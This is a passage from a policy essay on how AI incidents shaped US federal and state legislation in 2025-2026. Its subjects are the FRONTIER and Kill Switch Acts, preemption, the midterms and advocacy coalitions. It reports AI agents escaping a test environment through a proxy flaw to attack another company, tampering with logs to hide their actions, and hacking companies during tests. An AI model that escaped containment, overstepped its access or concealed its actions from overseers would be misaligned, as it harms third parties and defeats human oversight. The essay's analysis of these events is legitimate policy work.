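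But Congress sets its own calendar. In March 2020 the first COVID-19 law went from introduction to the president's signature in two days. The Associated Press article *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* also draws a comparison with the COVID-19 response, as well as with the 2008 bank rescue. In both crises the White House wanted a law. The lack of time in 2026 resulted partly from reluctance to legislate, although it also helped anyone who preferred delay.

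Some supporters of regulation also did not treat the breach as an emergency. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said the Senate should return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" involving AI occurred before the election, and otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session. He evidently did not consider the breach such an event.

Preemption was a more serious obstacle, because it divided people who agreed about the danger. Republicans and companies wanted a federal law to replace state rules, while many safety advocates feared losing the protections they had won. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backed the Kill Switch Act, objected that the FRONTIER Act would preempt state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

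The states' earlier success had made a federal deal harder. Before California passed SB 53, frontier-risk advocates had little to lose from a weak federal law, but by 2026 such a law could have preempted three state laws.

The same dispute came up in October, when Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill among a few congressional offices. The draft would let the government ask a court to block a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways. The draft would also override SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic replied that it would revise the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *October 2026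 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

The president's opposition probably mattered most. In September Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy". He said that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as an indication that he would not sign a bill with new rules. Speaker Johnson largely deferred to Trump. After the White House lunch, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, and praised the companies' commitments. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also suggests that presidential support matters, since the House passed it only after a new administration had backed it.

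Trump's position only partly explains why the bill stalled. Thune and Cruz kept negotiating despite it, and Cruz attributed the stall to the lack of agreement between the parties. The simplest reading is that disagreement over preemption and the Commerce Department's powers held up the bill in the Senate, and that if the senators had agreed, the White House would have stopped it in the House or with a veto.

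The accord may also have eased pressure on Congress by making the problem look solved. But the talks had stalled before the companies signed it, so it cannot have caused the initial stall.

### Executive action under existing powers

The federal government responded to the breach without new legislation. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their safeguards and recent security incidents. The next day three federal agencies released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They included advice to limit the agents' network access and keep monitoring systems out of their reach, which corresponds closely to what went wrong in July.

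In early October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about early February 2027.

The breach's federal grade is therefore executive action, though it could rise to statute because the two-year period runs until July 2028. The breach's effect on the agenda is easier to see than that of the earlier cyberattacks, because it led to a dedicated hearing and a Senate investigation, and sponsors from both parties openly cited it. The number of new bills is weaker evidence, because at least some were ready before the breach.

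### Did any state pass a law because of the breach?

The breach played no part in the passage of Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face's announcement. The law's requirement for outside audits therefore did not depend on a focusing event.

Company support probably helped in Illinois. Anthropic was the first major AI laboratory to endorse the bill. In early June, OpenAI was urging Congress to build on state measures, including the Illinois bill, and called this approach "reverse federalism". A company that expects several states to pass laws has a reason to back one that other states can copy.

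California's case is less clear. On September 9 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates one for registering AI auditors. He also called on the federal government to do its part. The legislature almost certainly gave both bills final approval after the July disclosure. A California governor normally has twelve days to act on a bill that arrives mid-session, and until the end of September if it arrives as the session closes. If these bills had reached Newsom before July 21, he would have had to decide by early August.

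The timing means the breach may have influenced the two laws, but there is little other evidence that it did. Both laws address a gap that existed before the breach. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that outsiders be able to check companies' claims, and such checks are of little use if anyone can claim to be an auditor. That September Newsom also signed more than a dozen children's online safety bills and 13 other AI bills, so new AI laws were common. Without evidence that sponsors used the breach to win votes, neither law meets the standard for a statute that resulted from it.

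State prosecutors reacted more directly. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, and 14 others demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and halt similar tests. Marshall then issued a subpoena to find out whether the company had broken the state's deceptive trade practices law. Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. As in Washington, the state response counts as executive action, largely because the officials who moved first already had the powers they used.

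### Did the midterms open a new window?

The elections of November 3, 2026, gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In Kingdon's terms, this is a window in the politics stream. Advocates knew the election date in advance, and the Democrats who in June had wanted to wait got the result they hoped for.

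In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But the question combined two subjects. Data centers have drawn opposition across the country because of the electricity, water and land they use, and someone who voted against one may have no opinion about rogue agents. The poll could still help frontier-risk advocates, because many winners will take the result as a mandate to regulate AI in some form.

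Democrats will have large new majorities, but they will still need Republican votes to pass most bills. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, four more than Democrats will have. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Unless Trump changes his mind, a frontier AI law will need substantial Republican support or a place in a bill he is unwilling to veto. The election did clearly change who will control the agenda. From January, Democrats can call hearings, issue subpoenas and bring bills to the House floor without asking Johnson.

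The breach also changed the bargaining over preemption. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. This would protect the California, New York and Illinois laws where they are stricter, but it would leave companies much further from the single national standard they want. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

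The states may act sooner than Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. Every state that has passed a frontier AI law had a Democratic governor and legislature at the time. But many of the winning candidates had promised to deal with data centers and digital surveillance, so frontier-risk advocates will have to compete for their attention.

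In early December, members of both parties in the outgoing Congress were trying to put limits on chip exports into the annual defence bill. Congress showed no sign of holding the lame-duck vote on frontier AI that Cruz had mentioned in September, and the bills of July and September will lapse when the new Congress begins in January.

Members were already preparing for that Congress. More than two dozen representatives from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran, the Kill Switch Act's Republican sponsor, as one of its leaders. The caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on its response, so if it works, a group of legislators will be prepared for the next breach.

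Democrats had not settled who would write the legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI, but incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. On December 1 Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer had not taken a position on the idea. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him, in which case the bill would lose its Republican co-author.

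## Did having a bill ready decide which windows produced law?

Having a bill ready helped its supporters but did not decide which windows produced law. The DEFIANCE Act had already passed the Senate once when the Grok scandal broke, and it still hasn't had a House vote. California's legislators introduced the bills that became the state's two chatbot laws after a bereaved family had sued. It seems to have mattered more whether the people who could block a bill were already willing to accept it.

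### How a proposal survives before a window opens

Kingdon thought specialists produce far more ideas than any government can consider, and that most of these ideas are dropped early. Hemesath and Wenzelburger restate the tests he thought a proposal must pass to survive.

A proposal must be technically feasible, meaning it would work in practice. An AI kill switch is only partly feasible. A company can turn off a model that runs on its own computers, but HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* points out that it can't turn off copies other people have already downloaded.

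A bill must also fit the values of the people who decide. Newsom vetoed California's stricter chatbot bill in 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban for minors, although he shared its sponsor's aim of protecting them.

The cost has to look tolerable, and politicians have to expect the public to go along. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on audits and incident reports, would charge large AI developers fees to pay for a public register of those developers. But it provides no money for the new official who would run the system, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 essay cross-posted from the Canary Institute's blog.

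Proposals rarely pass all these tests at the first attempt. Kingdon used the phrase "softening up" for the years in which advocates circulate an idea, revise it, combine it with others and get specialists and politicians used to it. Klobuchar and other senators were already backing a ban on publishing intimate images without consent in 2017, eight years before the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. The Act also reused parts of other laws, as the enacted text on Congress Docket shows. Its definition of an intimate image comes from the 2022 law that let victims sue, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule with powers it already had over unfair and deceptive business practices.

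The FRONTIER Act went through this process much faster. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it seven weeks after publishing their 269-page draft of a broader AI bill. By then they had cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and closed a loophole for companies that spend heavily on AI but earn little, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. They had also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections.

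Lawmakers split up the draft partly for procedural reasons. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill might have had to go through as many as eight House committees. Eleven smaller bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### What happens when no proposal is ready?

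Hemesath and Wenzelburger argue that Kingdon's tests presuppose a fair amount of knowledge. Most policy debates involve what they call "interpretative ambiguity", where people have plenty of information but disagree about what it means. Some involve "epistemic ambiguity", where a danger is so new that specialists don't even know which data to collect.

Their example is a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first officials do not know what caused the rise, which neighbourhoods are at risk or whether the water will go down again. Nobody can say whether a sea wall would work or be worth its cost, so no proposal can pass the tests. Once some data comes in, people who want a wall and people who want to restrict building begin their familiar argument.

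While knowledge is that scarce, Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect policymakers to use "ad hoc solutions", general stopgaps that officials often borrow from another field and choose because they seem acceptable and reassuring. Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops is one of their examples. Hemesath and Wenzelburger therefore add an exception to the framework's standard hypothesis that a proposal is much less likely to reach the agenda if it fails Kingdon's tests. The exception applies to proposals that offer a stopgap for a danger nobody yet understands.

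The government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 fits this description well. No federal law required licenses for AI models, so officials used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. But officials also use old powers against dangers they understand well. The Federal Communications Commission applied a 1991 law to the fake Biden calls, in which a cloned voice told people not to vote, and that danger was easy to understand.

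Two proposals from September 2026 also look like ad hoc solutions. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes one of them, a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar to ban "superintelligence" permanently, which they define to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities. The ban is a strict application of the precautionary principle. However, campaigners had wanted to stop superintelligence well before the breach.

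The other proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, came from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, who cited the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would in effect leave the solution for later, by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, develop ways to find and control AI agents.

Neither proposal has become law, and the breach is a poor example of an empty policy stream. Members of Congress introduced three bills within three days of OpenAI's admission, and senators spent September arguing over which remedy to adopt, which is much closer to the crowded debate Kingdon described. The idea of ad hoc solutions may explain executive action in the United States better than legislation, because a few officials can quickly put an existing power to a new use, whereas hundreds of legislators have to agree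 on the wording of a statute.

### Eight bills compared

In the table, a text counts as ready if somebody had drafted or introduced it before the event became public. The federal dates come from the bill histories on Congress Docket, The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* and LegiScan. Months run from the month of the event to the month of signing, or to early December 2026 for bills still pending. The DEFIANCE Act appears twice because its sponsors used two scandals.

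| Bill | Level | Event | Was the text ready? | Months to enactment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Federal | School deepfakes, October 2023 | Partly: an earlier bill covered real images, but the removal rule was new | 19 | Law, May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act (2024) | Federal | Taylor Swift images, January 2024 | Probably, in draft | None | Passed the Senate, then lapsed |
| DEFIANCE Act (2025) | Federal | Grok scandal, January 2026 | Yes | None after 11 | Passed the Senate, no House vote |
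| SB 243 | California | Setzer lawsuit, October 2024 | No bill yet | 12 | Law, October 2025 |
| SB 1119 | California | Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | No, but a related bill existed | 13 | Law, September 2026 |
| SB 53 | California | None | Its predecessor, SB 1047, existed | Not applicable | Law, September 2025 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Law, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Yes, as part of a June draft | None after almost 5 | No law yet |
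| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Yes, in a draft dated July 13 | None after almost 5 | No law yet |

Every bill in the table that was complete before its event has so far failed to become law, while all three laws that followed an event contained at least some new text. This pattern reflects where the bills were at least as much as when they were written. The complete bills were all in Congress, where it is much harder to pass anything, and two of the three laws came from a state where one party controlled the whole government.

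### Ready bills that did not become law

The DEFIANCE Act is the clearest evidence that a finished bill is not enough to produce a law. Its sponsors had prepared for the usual objections. Laurel Lee, its leading Republican supporter in the House, said that "extensive work" had dealt with any free-speech problems and that the bill left online platforms' legal protections unchanged, according to Roll Call. The House version had nearly 60 co-sponsors from both parties by the summer of 2026, IBTimes UK reports. In November Ocasio-Cortez told reporters that the bill's advocates were also optimistic about the White House, according to CBS News.

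The Senate's version of the bill stalled in the House, although all of this should have made it easy to pass. Its official timeline ends on January 13, 2026, the day it arrived there, with the words "held at the desk". Only the House's leaders could schedule a vote, and further drafting would not have forced them to.

The two bills on the Hugging Face breach are weaker evidence because they have had less than five months, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act needed 19. Having text ready did help their sponsors move quickly. The posted copy of the FRONTIER Act is timestamped the morning of July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted its role, and the sponsors could not have written it overnight. They introduced the bill on July 23. The early start gave them a concrete proposal while the breach was still news, but it did not get them a committee vote.

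Sponsors can also reintroduce the same bills when the next Congress begins in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's outlook, finds support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If the FRONTIER Act passes in 2027, the work done before the breach may have mattered after all.

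### Laws written after the event

California's SB 243 shows that a bill doesn't have to exist when the event happens. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. Padilla may have been thinking about chatbots before then, but he must have introduced the bill after the suit, because the state's next legislative session didn't begin until December. The bill became law twelve months after Garcia sued.

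SB 1119 is a less clear example because its text was new, although many of the people and ideas behind it came from earlier bills. Its framework came from the ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed in early 2026, months after the Raines had sued. But Common Sense Media had also backed the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, and legislators could start from SB 243, which was already law.

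The TAKE IT DOWN Act's ban on publishing real intimate images had been before Congress for years, but its removal rule was new. Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the rule eight months after the pictures appeared in Aledo, which was still early enough for it to become law.

Kingdon argued that specialists who wait for a subject to attract attention will finish too late. These three laws suggest that his warning depends on how long the attention lasts. More schools kept finding deepfakes, and more families kept suing chatbot companies, so legislators had a year or more to write bills. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of September 11, which it could hardly have done without provisions already drafted. A ready bill is probably most useful after a single shock that may not recur soon.

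SB 53 and SB 315 did not need a focusing event. SB 53 is the more informative case because Newsom had vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, a year earlier. Wiener had a finished bill on the same subject both times, and both passed the legislature easily. The difference was that he had rewritten the second to suit the governor.

### How much can so few cases prove?

The DEFIANCE Act shows that having a bill ready does not guarantee a law, and SB 243 shows that a law can follow an event even when no bill was ready. In Kingdon's framework, readiness only makes a law more likely, so neither case counts against it. These eight bills are not enough to estimate how much readiness improves a bill's chances.

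The cases also aren't independent. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act responded to the same breach and faced the same House leaders and president. The three California laws went to the same governor. The cases are also among the best-known AI bills in the country, and a fair sample would include the hundreds that died with little notice outside state capitols.

A more basic problem is that some bill is almost always ready. With more than 1,500 AI bills before American legislatures in 2026, an advocate can find one that roughly suits almost any incident. Having a bill ready therefore cannot explain why one incident led to a law and another did not.

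A fairer measure of a bill's readiness would record, on the day of the event, whether a text existed, how far it had advanced and which known objections its sponsors had answered. The DEFIANCE Act would have scored very well on that measure in January 2026. Counting a bill as ready only when the people able to block it already accept it could save the theory, and would fit SB 1047 and SB 53. But it would make the theory true by definition, since a bill that nobody with power wants to block will usually pass. It would also turn a claim about the policy stream into one about the politics stream.

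The chatbot lawsuits could provide a better test than these eight bills. Only some states had chatbot bills pending when the Raines sued in August 2025. If those states passed laws sooner than the others, after allowing for party control, that would be evidence that having a bill ready helps.

### When a stored bill does not fit the new problem

None of Kingdon's tests covers whether a proposal would prevent the event that eventually opens a window, and no one could apply such a test in advance. Advocates who prepare early therefore risk having a good solution to a different problem when the window opens.

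The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes loss of control, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models broke out during this kind of test, so HotHardware concluded that the bill would not have covered the event its sponsors were citing.

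That conclusion is slightly too strong. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped and attacked another company. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The bill's requirement that companies be able to shut down their systems would apply with or without an incident. Still, the drafters were evidently not thinking of a breakout like this one, since they finished the text before anyone announced the intrusion.

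Wording reused from an older law can cause similar trouble in a new law that otherwise fits the problem. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took its definition of an intimate image from a law about real images. This may be why the Congressional Research Service raised doubts about whether platforms have to remove deepfakes, which were the reason the girls from Aledo went to Congress.

Numbers are easy to copy from bill to bill too. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing-power threshold as SB 1047 did two years earlier. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, a fixed threshold will miss those models. The official in charge could raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold but not lower it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

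Provisions that legislators wrote after an event tended to fit it better. The 48-hour removal rule addressed what had gone wrong in Aledo, and Adam's Law required companies to warn parents, which the Raines said nobody had done for them. SB 243 predated the Raines' lawsuit and relied on crisis referrals, which OpenAI says Adam had already received. Having a bill ready saves time, but drafting one after an event gives legislators a chance to learn what went wrong first.

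### Would the September proposals have prevented the breach?

Critics made a similar objection to the remedies under discussion in September 2026, mainly independent audits and a duty of care. They argued that the breach was an engineering failure and that none of these remedies dealt with the engineering.

The details partly support them. OpenAI had left its safeguards off to measure what its models could do. According to HotHardware, the test environment connected to the outside only through a proxy, an intermediary server that the models used to fetch software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. A law aimed directly at this failure would set rules for how companies isolate dangerous tests and when they may run them without safeguards.

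Audits and a duty of care were much older ideas, and both had been in SB 1047 in 2024. They also had unusually broad support by 2026. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both favoured disclosure and outside audits, according to Saxena. Critics could infer that such proposals survive because companies find them acceptable, and that a bill to restrict how companies run their own experiments would be less likely to survive.

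Supporters can reply that writing good rules for tests requires knowing what happens in them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to report the breach under the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. All three states use the same narrow definition of a reportable incident, so without serious harm, only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply.

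Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR later found that the agents had interfered with logs, which makes deception easier to establish. But the deception category also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, which remains hard to prove because the damage was small and nobody was hurt.

The FRONTIER Act would close most of this gap. Under the text on LegiScan, a developer would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if it harmed nobody. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this as covering every escape from a test environment, but calls for the sponsors to define "loss of control" so that no company can argue otherwise. The bill would also override the three state laws. On this point it would be stricter than they are, although advocates had feared that a federal law would weaken the rules.

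A report sent after the breach might help prevent another, though it would come too late to stop the first. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, including how secure the test environment was, whether OpenAI had seen warning signs and how long it took to notice the attack. Anthropic's admission on July 30 that its own models had hacked three companies during tests strengthens their case. Companies that had to report such incidents could learn from one another's mistakes.

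Outside assessment is also more relevant to the breach than the critics allow. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers, roughly five companies, hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their protections are adequate, including for models they use only internally. An assessor would probably not have found an unknown flaw in the proxy, but a competent one might have questioned why so little stood between the internet and a model with its safeguards off. The yearly audit the bill would require of more companies is less useful here, because it mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, and the list of required contents doesn't include isolating tests.

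It is harder to say what a duty of care would have done. Running a dangerous test carelessly could well breach a duty to take reasonable precautions, but Reuters could not determine what the negotiators meant by "reasonable", and the negotiators never agreed on a text.

The reply is weakest on what a report would contain. The FRONTIER Act requires a report to give little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, although the official in charge could ask for more by regulation. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill gives that official no power to demand documents or testimony about an incident. American aviation, by contrast, has a confidential system for reporting near misses and a crash investigator with subpoena power. Arnold and Llerena also want investigative powers, since officials often can't know what to ask until something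 has gone wrong.

The critics are therefore right that these proposals would probably not have stopped the July breach, but the proposals are still relevant to it. The closest match to the actual failure is still the practices for testing AI agents that three federal agencies published in October. The agencies had the advantage of writing after the breach, but no company has to follow their advice.

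## Could frontier-risk advocates use windows opened by other harms?

Frontier-risk advocates have tried to use the attention that deepfakes and chatbot deaths attracted, with mixed results. They can add rules on catastrophic risk to a bill about one of these harms, campaign against the harm itself to gain allies and standing, or join the people it affects in defending the states' power to regulate AI. Defending state power has achieved the most, because it helped stop Congress from blocking state AI laws in 2025.

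Adding frontier rules to other bills has achieved very little. As of early December 2026, no known law prompted by deepfakes or chatbot deaths has also required safety frameworks, incident reports or audits for catastrophic risk. The closest is a Connecticut law that combines chatbot rules with protections for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies.

### Putting frontier rules in a child-safety bill

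The clearest attempt was in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored HB 286 in January 2026. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required the largest developers to publish and follow a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks. It would also have required a "child protection plan" from those with a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors.

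Much of Utah's bill resembled California's SB 53, including its threshold for catastrophic harm. But it would have required developers to report a loss of control that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. Unlike SB 53, it might therefore have covered an escape like Mythos's.

Fiefia argued for the bill by citing the case of Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI. He told the House that the company had rushed out its chatbot to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The case was disputed, but his account of it connected the two halves of the bill, because a company that skips checks on how its model affects children might also skip checks on whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

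On February 12, the White House opposed the bill in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called it "unfixable" without explaining why. The Utah House majority leader then had the bill set aside, and it never got a final vote. Speaker Mike Schultz said that the House would keep studying the bill but would "for sure" go ahead with a separate one on companion chatbots, News From The States reported.

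The child-safety half of the bill won Fiefia allies. A parents' group, Parents RISE!, defended the bill as the "bare minimum". Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to President Trump to object to the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). But these allies had less influence on Utah's Republican leaders than the White House did.

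Legislators in at least four other states considered bills that combined the two subjects in 2026.

| State | Combined bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286 | No final House vote |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 | Passed the House 94–0, but the Senate version died |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Postponed indefinitely |
| Illinois | HB 4705 | In the House Rules Committee at its last recorded action, in March |
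| Connecticut | SB 5 | Became law, with whistleblower protections as its frontier part |

The sponsors of Tennessee's bill had the White House's comments before the vote. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, told a state advisory council that the bill's text reflected those comments, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). Amendments had narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk and let companies publish summaries instead of full internal documents, though it is unclear which changes the White House requested. The Senate sent its version back to committee on April 15, the day before the House vote recorded in LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate version as dead nine days later.

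In Nebraska, Senator Tanya Storer's LB 1083 would have required large frontier developers and chatbot providers to publish plans covering both catastrophic risks and risks to children. It failed, but the same legislature passed a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act by adding it to a bill on farm data, according to LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026). Legislators were therefore willing to combine unrelated subjects in one bill, but they left out the frontier rules.

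Illinois had the opposite result. Representative Daniel Didech introduced a bill that combined child-safety measures with outside audits of large frontier developers (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*). He also sponsored SB 315 in the House, which covered only frontier AI and kept an audit requirement. SB 315 passed the House unanimously, according to Capitol News Illinois. Where the governor and legislature already favoured frontier rules, those rules did not need to be attached to a child-safety bill.

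Connecticut's SB 5 is officially titled "An Act Concerning Online Safety" (Faegre Drinker, 2026). It restricts companion chatbots for minors and forbids frontier developers from punishing whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Some of the press treated it mainly as a chatbot law, as in International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*.

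SB 5's history suggests that it passed as a broad package rather than as a frontier rule carried through a window opened by other harms. In a late amendment, its main author, Senator James Maroney, combined proposals from several committees, including rules on hiring software and on labelling AI-generated content. PPC Land (2026) found that no single issue drove the bill. The chatbot rules may have made the package easier to support, but there is no direct evidence that they won votes for the whistleblower section. That section was also modest and did not require companies to make their models safer.

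Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, combined frontier risk with other AI harms in a draft she released on March 18, 2026. According to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft would regulate chatbots for children, let people sue developers over defective AI systems, and create an Energy Department programme to evaluate advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. This was only a discussion draft, but its evaluation programme came almost word for word from an existing frontier bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

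### Campaigning against the harm itself

ControlAI, which now campaigns against superintelligence, focused on deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. Its *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 British legislators endorsed the group's policy and that most organisations in its coalition came from outside the AI risk field. The group also drafted bills for Britain and the United States. Its *Campaign Statement* invited members of Parliament to propose an amendment the group had already written, much as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs wait with a solution ready.

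The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, launched a campaign against deepfakes in February 2024, shortly after fake images of Taylor Swift spread. The institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists partners that would probably not have joined a campaign about extinction, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women.

Both groups wanted to regulate the companies that build AI models as well as the people who misuse them. Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, made ControlAI's case by describing a supply chain that begins with a few model developers. An open letter that month also asked governments to make developers prevent such misuse. More than 850 people had signed it by February 23, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024). PYMNTS reported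 that the effort was led by Yoshua Bengio, who later supported California's SB 1047.

If Congress had accepted the campaigners' proposal, a deepfake law could have set a precedent for holding developers responsible for what their models make possible. The TAKE IT DOWN Act addresses the campaigners' concern about deepfakes but places no duty on model developers, so it leaves out the part of the proposal most useful for frontier regulation.

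The campaigns may still have helped in less visible ways, since a legislator who has worked with a group on deepfakes may be more willing to meet it about superintelligence. The best test would be how many of ControlAI's 64 British supporters later backed its superintelligence campaign, but its summary of the deepfake campaign does not include that figure.

Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, has the longest record on both frontier risk and deepfakes. According to Encode's *What We Do*, it held an event on Capitol Hill with Francesca Mani, one of the girls in the New Jersey deepfake case, and Senators Ted Cruz, Dick Durbin and Amy Klobuchar. In December 2024, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation led more than 30 organisations in asking the House to pass both deepfake bills. Encode now lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act among its successes, alongside the frontier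 laws of California, New York and Illinois.

This work gave Encode contacts in both parties, but its allies on deepfakes did not always support its other positions. Cruz championed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but he also led the Senate effort to restrict state AI laws, and Encode fought that effort. Deepfakes were also part of Encode's own agenda, because the group treats preventing harm to children and preventing loss of control as parts of the same mission.

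Two bills from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal show how little a frontier-risk bill can gain from sharing sponsors with a bill on other harms. On September 29, 2025, they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to the Energy Department for testing before deployment. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, called the bill an "exciting step". A month later the two senators introduced the GUARD Act on companion chatbots, and Hawley held a press conference about children whom chatbots had allegedly guided towards self-harm.

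The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the GUARD Act the following April. The frontier bill had gone to Cruz's Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since. The different committees may explain some of the difference, but the families' testimony helped the bill about their children without visibly helping the frontier bill.

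### The alliance that defeated the federal moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's main budget bill. Encode, Common Sense Media and two other groups rallied 77 organisations against the plan that month, according to Common Sense Media (2025). The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, so a state that kept enforcing its AI laws could lose funding. By the time of the Senate vote, Americans for Responsible Innovation had helped bring together more than 130 groups and 260 state legislators, according to MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*.

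The alliance argued mainly from harms that people already knew about. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, Encode warned about deepfake pornography and scams against the elderly and did not mention catastrophe. Megan Garcia, whose son died after using Character.AI, wrote that a moratorium would let companies release products that "sexually groom children and encourage suicide".

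Cruz tried to save the moratorium by negotiating with Blackburn, one of its Republican critics. Their compromise would have shortened it to five years and exempted child-safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. But the exemption would not have covered a law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group, argued that technology companies could have used those words to challenge almost any online child-safety law (NCOSE).

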